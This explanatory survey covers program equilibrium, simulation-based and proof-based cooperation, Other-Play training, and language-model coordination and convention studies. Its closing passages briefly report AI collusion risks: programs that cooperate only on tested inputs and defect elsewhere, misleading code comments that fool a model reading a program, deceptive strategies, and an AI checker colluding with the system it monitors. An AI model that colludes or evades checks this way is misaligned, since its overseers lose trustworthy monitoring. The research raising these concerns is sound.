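In the interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Filan called the long chains a little wasteful. Oesterheld agreed, but suggested that software could analyse the two programs and work out how the chain must end without running it.

Oesterheld compares his program to *tit for tat*, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. He turns other strategies for repeated games into programs in the same way and proves that the programs inherit the strategies' properties. But a program that runs only one simulation has information about only one earlier move, so it can't play Skyrms's Trigger strategy, which depends on whether the other player has ever defected.

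The grounded program also cooperates with CooperateBot, as FairBot does. Barasz and colleagues considered this a flaw, but Oesterheld is less sure that it is one when the opponent's designer knows the field. Suppose Alan is equally likely to submit CooperateBot or a program that cooperates only with opponents that cooperate with CooperateBot. If Fiona's program defects against CooperateBot, it gains 1 against CooperateBot and loses 3 against the other program.

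### Three or more players

With three players, the number of simulations can grow without limit because each program has to run both of the others. If a program cooperates outright with probability e and otherwise starts two new simulations, it starts 2(1 − e) on average. When e is 0.1, this average is 1.8, so the tenth level has about 357 simulations on average. The chance s that a program ever finishes satisfies s = e + (1 − e)s², and for e below 1/2 the relevant solution is s = e/(1 − e). With an e of 0.1, a program finishes in only one case in nine. An e of 1/2 or more would prevent endless simulation, but the programs would then cooperate without simulating the others at least half the time.

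Each program could instead simulate one randomly chosen opponent, but *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Emery Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) gives an example where this fails. Players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives all three players 3, or defect, which gives only the defector 8. Player 1 can take 3 from either of them and give it to the other. If everyone cooperates, each gets 6. If player 2 defects, she gets 11 if nobody reacts, 8 if only player 1 punishes her, and 5 if player 3 also defects in response. Player 1 therefore has to help punish her. But if his program simulates only player 2's program and that program defects, he can't tell whether player 2 defected first or was punishing player 3.

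Their solution gives every program the same list of random numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose e is 0.1 and the list begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.04. The programs look for the first number below e, which is 0.04, and then proceed as follows:

- A program whose list starts at 0.04 acts without looking at anyone.
- A program whose list starts at 0.35 runs all three programs on the list from 0.04, then responds to what they did.
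- The real programs have the whole list. They run all three programs on both shorter lists and respond to both sets of actions.

All the simulations stop at 0.04, so they can't multiply without end. The programs are in effect playing a repeated game in which only the last round is real. No program can determine which round is the last, because a simulated program isn't given the numbers missing from the front of its list. Each program has access to every earlier round, so it can play Trigger, and player 1's program can identify who defected first.

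The programs would repeat many of the same simulations, and for small e the average running time would be infinite even though they are certain to halt. Storing the results makes it finite. (*Commitment games with conditional information disclosure* had already extended Oesterheld's programs to more than two players, including players with private information.)

Emery Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem for these programs that holds if e is small enough. It is much like the one for Kalai and colleagues' devices, but it covers any number of players. However, the players have to agree on the source of the random numbers and on e. Filan points out that there are many public sources of random numbers and no obvious one to use. Programs with different values of e still halt, but their interaction no longer matches a repeated game.

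Without a shared list, each program has to run its simulations on private numbers. The paper uses an example of three pirates with 30 gold pieces to show what can go wrong. If all three cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who runs off with more than his share gets 14, and the pirates who cooperate get nothing. A single lawyer can't stop him, but if two pirates hire lawyers, all three get 9.

Suppose the first pirate's program defects with probability 3/4. It bases this choice on a number far enough down the list that it does the same thing in every round an opponent simulates. Each of the others therefore sees a defection three-quarters of the time, independently of the other and of what the first pirate really does. If each hires a lawyer after seeing a defection, both do so with probability 9/16, and the first pirate gets 9. Otherwise he gets 14 if he defects and 10 if he cooperates, an average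 of 13. His overall average is 10.75, more than his fair share of 10. He would still average about 10.66 if the others responded by defecting instead. With a shared list, the other two would see the same defections and could hire their lawyers together.

Private random numbers are enough in the example with players 1, 2 and 3, because the two punishments add up. Player 2 gains 5 by defecting and loses 3 from each punishment, whether or not the other occurs. Each of the other players catches at least a share 1 − e of her defections, so defecting leaves her worse off on average if 5 is less than 6(1 − e), that is, if e is below 1/6. But Emery Cooper and colleagues prove that in general, without shared random numbers, simulation can't produce every equilibrium that exact-copy programs can.

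### If the other player reasons as you do

Fiona may not need to inspect Alan's program or his mind if she knows that he thinks exactly as she does. In his *Scientific American* column, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called reasoning of this kind *superrationality*. In the prisoner's dilemma, it goes like this:

1. Alan faces the same problem as I do and reasons about it in the same way.
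2. Whatever I decide, he will decide too.
3. So either we both cooperate, for 3 each, or we both defect, for 1 each.
4. So I should cooperate.

She can conclude "I will" without adding "if you will", because she has ruled out the outcomes in which only one of them acts.

A *causal decision theorist*, who judges an act only by what it causes, rejects the last step. Fiona and Alan choose separately, so her choice has no effect on his. She gets 1 more by defecting, however likely he is to cooperate. Their similarity makes her choice *evidence* about his, just as a neighbour's umbrella is evidence of rain without causing it.

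An *evidential decision theorist* replies that Fiona should compare the payoffs she can expect given each choice. If Alan matches her choice with probability r, she can expect 3r if she cooperates and r + 4(1 − r) if she defects. Cooperating is better if r is above 2/3, so the players don't have to be identical. A causal decision theorist can agree that r is 0.9 and still tell her to defect, because he thinks she shouldn't treat r as something her choice controls.

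In Hi-Lo, the two theories are closer, since neither player gains by choosing differently from the other. But being similar to her partner doesn't give a causal decision theorist a reason to choose high. If she expects to choose low, she expects her partner to choose low too, so low is her best reply. Superrational players compare only high-high with low-low, so they choose high.

Similarity can also hinder coordination when the players need to do different things. If Ann and Bob reason exactly alike and ignore everything that distinguishes them, both will go shopping or both will go to the nursery. To divide the tasks, they have to use some difference between them, such as who works nearer the shop.

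It is hard to know how similar two people are. Oesterheld wonders whether even a brother who grew up in the same way would be similar enough. Two exact copies of a program, however, can easily meet. Programs that read each other can also avoid the causal objection, because the choice of program affects the other player. If Alan changes his program, a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself will read the change and defect.

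In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2023), Oesterheld, Johannes Treutlein and co-workers replaced the all-or-nothing test with degrees of similarity. As Duclaux and colleagues describe it, each program receives only a single number measuring how similar the two programs are, and uses it to set its probability of cooperating. Suppose Fiona and Alan both submit "cooperate if the other program is similar enough", and two copies always pass the test. If Alan switches to always defecting, but his new program still passes with probability d, he gets 1 + 3d on average. He gains nothing by switching as long as d is at most 2/3. The measure therefore has to detect changes in what a program does, not just in how its code looks.

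### Seeing only part of the other program

Duclaux and colleagues studied programs that have partial access to each other. In their model, a program receives a *belief* instead of its opponent's code. The belief gives a probability for each program that the opponent might be. The real opponent determines this belief but can't always be identified from it.

They used a library of eight programs, including CooperateBot, DefectBot, DUPOC and CUPOD. Their prisoner's dilemma has the payoffs used here, each reduced by 1, which doesn't affect the strategy. They varied two quantities:

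- *Transparency* is the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the belief removes. It ran from 0, where the program learns nothing, to 1, where it knows exactly which program it faces, in steps of 0.01.
- *Caution* is the probability that a program must give to opponents it would cooperate with before it cooperates. It took nine values from 0 to 1.

They also used behavioural signals of similarity, based on whether two programs act alike against most opponents, and syntactic signals, based on the structure of the programs' code.

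For each combination, Duclaux and colleagues calculated the equilibria, then simulated a form of evolution called *replicator dynamics*, in which programs meet at random and those that earn more than the average become more common. For some of the combinations, the table gives the lowest transparency level at which full cooperation became an equilibrium.

| Caution | Signal | Transparency needed for full cooperation |
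|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | syntactic | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | behavioural | 0.14 |
| 0.8 | behavioural | 0.48 |
| 1 | either | 1 |

The change was abrupt. With caution fixed at 0.8, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47, but at 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared and every simulated population reached it. Below the thresholds, populations ended in mutual defection, except in a few narrow ranges where behavioural signals produced endless cycles with some cooperation.

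With full transparency, the equilibria fell into three groups. Both players always cooperated in the first and always defected in the second. In the third, each player chose at random among three programs, and both cooperated 61 per cent of the time. DUPOC had a probability of at least 1/9 in every fully cooperative equilibrium, and no other program appeared in all of them. Every simulated population ended in full cooperation, although most ended as a mix of DUPOC, CooperateBot and a tit-for-tat program.

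These results come from small programs that the researchers chose by hand. When they repeated the full-transparency analysis with three other libraries, populations reached full cooperation every time in two of them and 97.5 per cent of the time in the third. Some outcomes depend on what is assumed about the unsolved question of proof lengths. Under the opposite assumption, 95.9 per cent of populations reached full cooperation with full transparency, and high transparency still supported cooperation, but there was no longer a single threshold.

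More information helps only if it reveals what the other program will do. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each player can always change her program's action without changing what her opponent sees, the possible outcomes are the same as in the original game, which here means mutual defection. For example, if an opponent can test a program only on certain inputs, the program could cooperate on those and defect on all others. They worry about collusion, and conclude that safety methods should account for how much AI agents can learn about each other.

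### Choosing a program is another coordination problem

Fiona and Alan still have to decide which programs to submit. Two DefectBots are still an equilibrium. Duclaux and colleagues prove that, at every level of transparency, if a pair of definite actions is an equilibrium of the original game, then two programs that always take those actions are also an equilibrium.

Suppose Fiona and Alan each choose between DefectBot and a grounded program with an e of 0.01. Two grounded programs get 3 each and two DefectBots get 1 each. If the programs differ, the grounded one gets 0.99 and DefectBot gets 1.03. The prisoner's dilemma has become a stag hunt, as it did with repetition, but here the risk is very small, because a grounded program that meets DefectBot loses only 0.01. Fiona should submit the grounded program if she thinks the chance that Alan will is above e/(2 − 2e), or about 0.5 per cent.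 DUPOC removes this risk, since it gets 1 against DefectBot.

It is harder to choose among the many cooperative equilibria. Oesterheld mentions one in which one player always cooperates and the other cooperates only 60 per cent of the time. If Fiona is the one who always cooperates, she averages 1.8 and Alan averages 3.4. The threat to defect against any other program can sustain this arrangement as well as it can sustain a fair one, as is also true of Kalai and colleagues' devices.

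Grounding doesn't help Sally and Joe choose a button either, unless their designers start from the same colour. Suppose Sally's program presses red outright with probability e and otherwise copies Joe's, while Joe's presses blue with probability e and otherwise copies hers. When e is small, each program presses red about half the time. Because the real programs make their random choices separately, they press the same colour about half the time, no more often than by tossing coins.

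### Programs from different designers

Two designers who both want mutual cooperation may still write very different programs. Oesterheld's 2022 note examines whether five such programs cooperate with each other in the prisoner's dilemma: the exact-copy program, DUPOC, PrudentBot, the grounded program, and the program that cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies its opponent's.

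The exact-copy program cannot cooperate with any of the others, because none of them is a copy of it. The other four can all cooperate with one another, and every pair of them is an equilibrium if e is at most 2/3 and PrudentBot makes a small allowance for the grounded program.

DUPOC cooperates with the grounded program even though DUPOC looks for proofs and the grounded program runs simulations. If DUPOC cooperates, the grounded program does too, because it either cooperates outright or copies DUPOC. A proof that the grounded program cooperates would make DUPOC cooperate, which would make the grounded program cooperate. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists, so both cooperate. Oesterheld explains that playing against the grounded program is like playing against a copy of oneself.

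PrudentBot needs the allowance because it cooperates with a program only if it can prove that the program defects against DefectBot. The grounded program cooperates with DefectBot with probability e, so it fails this test. Oesterheld's version of PrudentBot instead requires a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot with a probability at or above a chosen threshold. If e is 0.05, a threshold of 90 per cent lets both programs cooperate, but a threshold of 99 per cent makes PrudentBot defect, and the grounded program cooperates only 5 per cent of the time.

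Designers in actual contests have often relied on cruder methods. Filan took part in a contest for short JavaScript programs, which disqualified any that ran too long. Many of the programs searched the opponent's code for a piece of text that, taken alone, would mean "I will cooperate with you". Oesterheld recalled an earlier tournament in which many programs also looked for particular words. He thought the winner had contained such words and defected anyway.

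## Learned agents and language models in coordination games

People wrote the programs in those contests and decided in advance how each should treat the others. A learned agent starts without such a rule. It tries actions and repeats those that have earned it a reward, so how it coordinates depends on the partners it trained with.

### Conventions that strangers don't share

Researchers often train agents by *self-play*, in which an agent practises with copies of itself. Self-play has produced programs that beat the best human players at chess, Go and poker. A program can play these games well even if its opponent doesn't understand its moves, but in a cooperative game its partner needs to understand them.

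*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) uses a game with ten levers to show how agents trained with copies of themselves can fail to coordinate with other agents. Two players each pull a lever without communicating. If they pull the same lever, they score 1 point for any of the first nine and 0.9 for the tenth. If they pull different levers, they score nothing. Suppose two copies of an agent happen to match on the fourth lever early in training. The reward makes both more likely to pull it again, and before long they always do. Another agent may settle on the seventh lever in the same way. Each agent scores the full point with its own copy, but the two agents score nothing together. Each has learned something like a convention in Lewis's sense, based on a precedent that the other has never seen.

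In the card game Hanabi, players see each other's cards but not their own, and together they build a stack of cards in each of five colours, for up to 25 points. A player can spend a turn on a hint, which points out all the partner's cards of one colour or number. In self-play, agents turn these hints into a private code that new partners can misread. Hu and colleagues describe an agent that named a certain colour as a signal to discard the first card, while its new partner took the hint as a signal to play the second.

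They trained twelve agents with each of four methods, varying the random starting point and the design of the neural network. The table gives the average scores.

| Training method | With the partner from training | With the other agents trained by the same method |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with a prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
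| Self-play with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

In the prediction task, agents guess whether each of their cards is ready to play or safe to discard, which encourages them to rely on what a hint literally shows. Hu and colleagues propose a method called Other-Play.

### Training with shuffled labels

Other-Play trains two agents on the same game with different labels. In the lever game, the computer shuffles the nine equal levers separately for each agent, so one agent's fourth lever may be the other's seventh. An agent that always pulls its own fourth lever then matches its partner one time in nine and can expect 0.11 points. The 0.9 lever is the only one of its kind, so both agents can still identify it after the shuffle, and if they both pull it they always match and get 0.9 points. Other-Play agents therefore learn to pull this lever, even though it is worth the least, and they succeed with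 any partner trained in the same way.

Let J(π₁, π₂) be the average score when the players use strategies π₁ and π₂. Self-play searches for the pair with the highest J(π₁, π₂). Other-Play searches for the pair with the highest average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)), where φ is a relabelling drawn at random from all those that leave the game unchanged.

Bacharach's team reasoners would also pull the 0.9 lever if they could describe the levers only as "the 0.9 one" and "the rest". Level-k players would pull one of the nine equal levers instead. If a level-0 player pulls levers at random, a level-1 player can expect 0.1 from each of the nine and 0.09 from the 0.9 lever. Players at higher levels make the same choice as the level-1 player. Hu and colleagues also used level-k training in Hanabi, and the resulting agents played badly with partners they had not trained with.

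They prove that if one designer uses Other-Play, the other can't do better with a different method, and that no other equilibrium between training methods has a higher payoff. But each designer still has to expect the other to use Other-Play. If both use self-play in the lever game, their agents match one time in nine and average 0.11, while an Other-Play agent that meets a self-play agent gets nothing. Both using self-play is therefore also an equilibrium, and the designers are in a Hi-Lo game. It is an easy one, because a designer does better with Other-Play if the other is more than about 11 per cent likely to use it.

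In Hanabi, the relabelling shuffles the colours. A code in which blue means "discard your first card" no longer works, because the partner may see those cards as red. The hint keeps its plain meaning, since it still points at the same cards. But shuffling doesn't remove every code. One agent used a hint of *any* colour to mean "play your fifth card", which still works after the shuffle because it treats all colours alike.

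Hu and colleagues also recruited twenty members of a board game club to play one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. People averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The Other-Play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks and worse on 3. The test was small, and the agents differed in more than their use of Other-Play. Still, the self-play agent did badly with people even though it averaged 20.99 points with agents that differed from it only in their random starting point.

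### What the method gives up

Sally and Joe's buttons differ only in colour, and every colour has the same payoff. An Other-Play agent in Sally's cell would treat the colours as interchangeable and press one at random, so it would match an identical partner one time in four. It would do this even after the broadcast about red, unless its designer had made the broadcast part of the game. Hu and colleagues accept this. They define their problem as one in which the players share no meaningful labels, and leave focal points to cases where players do share them.

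Ignoring labels also makes it hard for an agent to join people who already have a convention. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) gives the example of robots that can avoid a collision by swerving left, swerving right or slowing down. Slowing down is sensible when neither side has a rule, but a robot that treats left and right as interchangeable can't take advantage of the fact that everybody else keeps to the right. *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2024) argues more generally that agents built to avoid specialised conventions fail with partners that use them.

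Two Other-Play agents can still fail to coordinate if the method has more than one optimal strategy. Suppose two players are rewarded only if they pull the same lever. One lever gives a reward of 0.5, and two identical levers give 1 each. Pulling the first lever yields 0.5, and so does picking one of the identical levers, on average, because the players match half the time. An agent that has learned the first strategy gets nothing with an agent that has learned the second. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* adds a tie-breaking function that consistently picks one of the optimal strategies. The agents' designers must use the same function, so they need to have agreed on one or have some reason to expect each other to use it.

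A later method, published by Hengyuan Hu and co-workers in 2021, targets private codes more directly. Each agent interprets its partner's past actions as if a fixed reference strategy had produced them. If that strategy is to act at random, the agent can infer from a hint about blue cards only that those cards are blue.

*Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) addresses a gap in Other-Play, which removes arbitrary conventions but doesn't tell agents what to coordinate on when several possible targets remain alike. The paper restores one way to tell the targets apart by using shared attention as a signal. For example, if two robots have to lift the same one of three identical crates and both are already attending to the same crate, it now differs from the others. The signal comes from the situation and not from a code learned in training, so it serves the same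 purpose as the radio did for Sally and Joe.

### Matching games with language models

A language model learns by predicting the next words in a large body of text, most of it written by people. Unlike a self-play agent, it therefore starts with many human associations, which other models have largely learned too. These shared associations might serve as focal points.

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 28 questions that Bardsley and co-workers had put to about fifty people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Each question lists several options, such as five years or five prizes. One prompt told the model it was paired with another language model and that both would earn points only if they chose the same option. Others asked it to guess its partner's choice or simply to pick an option. The researchers asked each question 90 times,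 using three random orders of the options.

They scored the answers with an index that Bardsley and co-workers had also reported, in which 1 is chance level. With five options, a score of 2.5 means that two answers drawn at random match half the time, and a perfect score is 5. The table shows average scores on the matching task for people and for two model families, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. Each family score pools the answers of two or three large models. For the last two rows, they also told the model in the prompt that it came from the city in question and that its partner was a person from there.

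| Who was trying to match | Amsterdam questions | Nottingham questions |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1.85 | 2.18 |
| Llama models | 2.24 | 2.50 |
| Qwen models | 1.92 | 2.14 |
| Llama models, told the city | 2.59 | 2.66 |
| Qwen models, told the city | 2.80 | 2.31 |

Models from the same family matched each other about as well as people did, or better. When Aharon and colleagues pooled seven models from three families, including OpenAI's GPT-oss, the models were still competitive with people on the Amsterdam questions but did clearly worse on the Nottingham ones.

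One experiment estimated how well models would coordinate with people by drawing answers from a mixture of people and GPT-oss-120B. With the basic prompt, the mixture scored 0.54 below people alone on the Amsterdam questions and 0.87 below on the Nottingham questions. Telling the model about the city cut these gaps to 0.09 and 0.49. The figures are a rough guide to how a mixed pair would do, because the answers were recorded and only about half the pairs joined a person with a model.

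People and models answered some questions differently. When asked to match on 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 or 2000, many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number. Most people said 2000 when they had to guess a partner's choice. In a list of prizes, people agreed strongly on "win money", while the models most often chose "win chocolate".

People and language models can both score highly while choosing different options. When the options were Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, most people chose Florida and scored 2.88. The models did poorly until a prompt recommended choosing the option least like the others. They then almost always chose Ontario, the only one outside the United States, and scored 2.86. Members of each group could match one another about equally well, but a person paired with a model would usually have failed to match.

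Aharon and colleagues varied how long the GPT-oss models reasoned before answering and found that longer reasoning didn't reliably improve their results. GPT-oss-120B often produced an elaborate argument and then fell back on the first option, which was useless because the order of the list was random. In other cases it chose something obscure, such as 1978, which it often picked when told that its partner was from Nottingham because the city's football club won the league that year. Further thought also doesn't help level-k players who start from different ideas of level 0.

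The seven models in the main analysis date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores may not hold for newer systems. Aharon and colleagues also ran the questions on GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro in a supplementary analysis.

Language models got better results with people in a bargaining game where the cue was easier to recognize. Two players sit at different places on a board scattered with discs, and each assigns every disc to one player or the other. If they agree on a disc, the chosen player gets its value. If they disagree, both lose a fifth of it. Paired with the recorded choices of students, GPT-oss-120B averaged 28.5 points and its human partner 32.0, for a total of 60.6, compared with 51.5 for two people. The smaller GPT-oss-20B earned about as much for itself as the larger model, but its partner earned only 18.8. A simple rule that gave each disc to the nearer player scored higher, with totals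 of 66 or 76 depending on which player used it. When both players notice distance as a cue, a model doesn't need to know much about human culture to coordinate with people.

### When the partner might play safe

Being good at matching doesn't guarantee success in a stag hunt, where a player has to trust its partner enough to give up a safe payoff. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) includes two stag hunts among its games. In the first, two stag hunters get 4 each and two hare hunters get 2 each. If only one player hunts stag, that player gets 0 and the hare hunter gets 3. Stag is the best reply for a player who thinks the other is more than 2/3 likely to choose it. The second version raises this threshold to 3/4. In both, a hare hunter gets more if the other player hunts stag, as in Aumann's game.

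The paper concludes overall that models from different companies and generations behave alike in competitive games but differ in how they cooperate. In a stag hunt, a model might therefore be wise to choose stag with a copy of itself but unwise to do so with a different model, even if both were trained on the same text.

Even models from the same family can behave in opposite ways. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) had pairs of agents running on the same model play a prisoner's dilemma for ten rounds. Of two Qwen3 models, the one with 4 billion parameters never cooperated and the one with 8 billion always did, so knowing a partner's model family would have been little help in predicting what it would do.

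Qwen3-14B's cooperation rate also fell by 58 percentage points when the prompt listed the same two actions in the opposite order. Other-Play trains agents not to depend on arbitrary details like this. The dependence may be harmless between two copies that read the same prompt, but two agents with differently worded prompts could choose different actions because of it.

### Conventions in populations of models

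Agents that meet repeatedly can also build up precedents. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) examined whether a whole population of language models would settle on one convention. A typical population had 24 agents, all running on the same model. At each step, two randomly selected agents each chose a name from a list of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the names matched and lost 50 if they didn't.

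Each agent could see the results of its last five encounters, including its partners' choices. The prompt didn't mention a wider population, and it listed the letters in a shuffled order each time. No agent had any incentive to produce agreement beyond its current pair.

All four models tested nevertheless reached a single convention. Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so by round 15, counting rounds for the population as a whole, and the older Llama 2 took longer. Populations of up to 200 agents also agreed on a convention, as did populations choosing from 26 names.

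The names that won were not a random selection. When the agents could use the whole alphabet, they always settled on A, because most of them chose it from the start. More surprisingly, a population could favour one name even if its members began without a preference. Ashery and colleagues followed agents running on Llama 3.1 that could choose only Q or M:

1. With no history, an agent chose M 50.8 per cent of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split.
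2. After one match, it almost always kept the same letter. After one mismatch, it almost always switched to the letter its partner had used. Neither letter had an advantage yet.
3. After two mismatches, the letters no longer got equal treatment. An agent that had played M and then Q went back to M 85 per cent of the time. An agent that had played Q and then M went back to Q only 45 per cent of the time.
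4. Over all the likely histories, the chance of choosing M was now 56 per cent. Later agents met M more often, matched on it more often and so kept it.

As with "heads" and "tails" in the level-k model, a slight bias was enough to determine the outcome. But this bias appeared only once agents had a history to respond to, so testing agents individually would not have revealed it.

Established conventions also varied in how easily a minority could overturn them. Ashery and colleagues started populations in full agreement on one letter and added *committed* agents that always used the other. In experiments with people, a committed group of about 25 per cent had been enough to change a convention. With Llama 3, one committed agent out of 48 (2 per cent) could overturn the weaker letter. With Llama 2, the most resistant convention gave way only when 67 per cent of the agents were committed to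 the alternative. Some Llama 3.1 populations abandoned their weaker letter without any committed agents.

Critics have objected that the models may be reproducing naming experiments described in their training text. Ashery and colleagues repeated the study with random character strings as names and with reworded prompts, and populations still converged on favoured names. But a model could reproduce the expected outcome of such an experiment even if the particular names never appeared in its training text.

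Bin Tareaf ran a similar game on twelve smaller models that anyone can download, and ten of them formed conventions. Six did so after 50 encounters, the earliest his test could detect one. In the five cases with detailed records, the agents matched in each of their first twenty encounters, always by choosing the first name in the list. They had nothing to negotiate, because every agent saw the same list in the same order.

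When he gave each agent its own shuffled list, those five models still converged on the same name as before, but they needed between 75 and 129 encounters. The order of the list had served as a focal point, and without it the agents converged more slowly through a shared preference for certain names. A standard simulation in which agents start without preferences takes about 2,076 encounters. Tipping points again varied widely. Of the seven models for which he could estimate one, two changed convention with a committed group of 20 per cent and five needed at least 30 per cent, so none fell in the human range of 21 to 25 per cent.

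Both studies used a single model for each population. The agents agreed quickly partly because they shared the same leanings and responded to the same history in the same way. If one model leans towards M and another towards Q, a mixed population might still agree eventually, because a mismatch prompts agents to change their choices. But the agents would have to learn from each other what copies of one model share from the start, and two agents that meet only once couldn't do that.

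### Models that read each other's programs

Two agents that meet only once could instead inspect each other. But a neural network's behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers, and another agent can't tell from them what the network will do. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by having a language model write each agent's strategy as ordinary computer code, which another language model can read.

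Their method improves the strategies in turns:

1. Hold player B's program fixed and show its code to the language model.
2. Have the model write a program for player A that does well against it.
3. Run the two programs, and test A's for errors.
4. Give the model the scores and error messages, and have it revise the program.
5. Hold A's program fixed and do the same for B.

The method gives feedback in words instead of adjusting a network's weights, as ordinary training would. Lin and colleagues report that it works in several standard coordination games and in a grid world where agents must forage together.

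The language model replaces FairBot's proof search. It can handle programs that differ in wording or are too complicated for a formal proof, but it can misjudge them. A misleading comment in the code might cause it to predict that a defector will cooperate, whereas a sound proof checker would never accept a proof of a false statement.

Taking turns doesn't determine which equilibrium the players reach, either. Suppose B's first program in Hi-Lo always chooses low. A's best reply is a program that chooses low against it, and if A's program also chooses low against every other program, B has no reason to change. A could get out of this equilibrium by writing "choose high if your code shows that you would follow", but this scores no higher against B's current program, so the language model would have to think of it unprompted, as a team reasoner might.

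Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had published the basic idea slightly earlier. They tested how well language models could predict what a program would do from its code, then had models write programs to play repeated games in pairs and in evolving populations. Some of the programs were cooperative, some pursued the highest payoff, and some were deceptive, so being able to read code gives a model new ways to earn trust and to abuse it.

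Easy coordination can also lead to outcomes people don't want. Duclaux and colleagues worry that an AI system checking another's work could collude with it. Limiting what the two can learn about each other may not prevent this if they are copies of one model, because their shared leanings already make the same options stand out to both. Using a different model as the checker would remove some of that overlap, though models trained on much the same text would still share some leanings.
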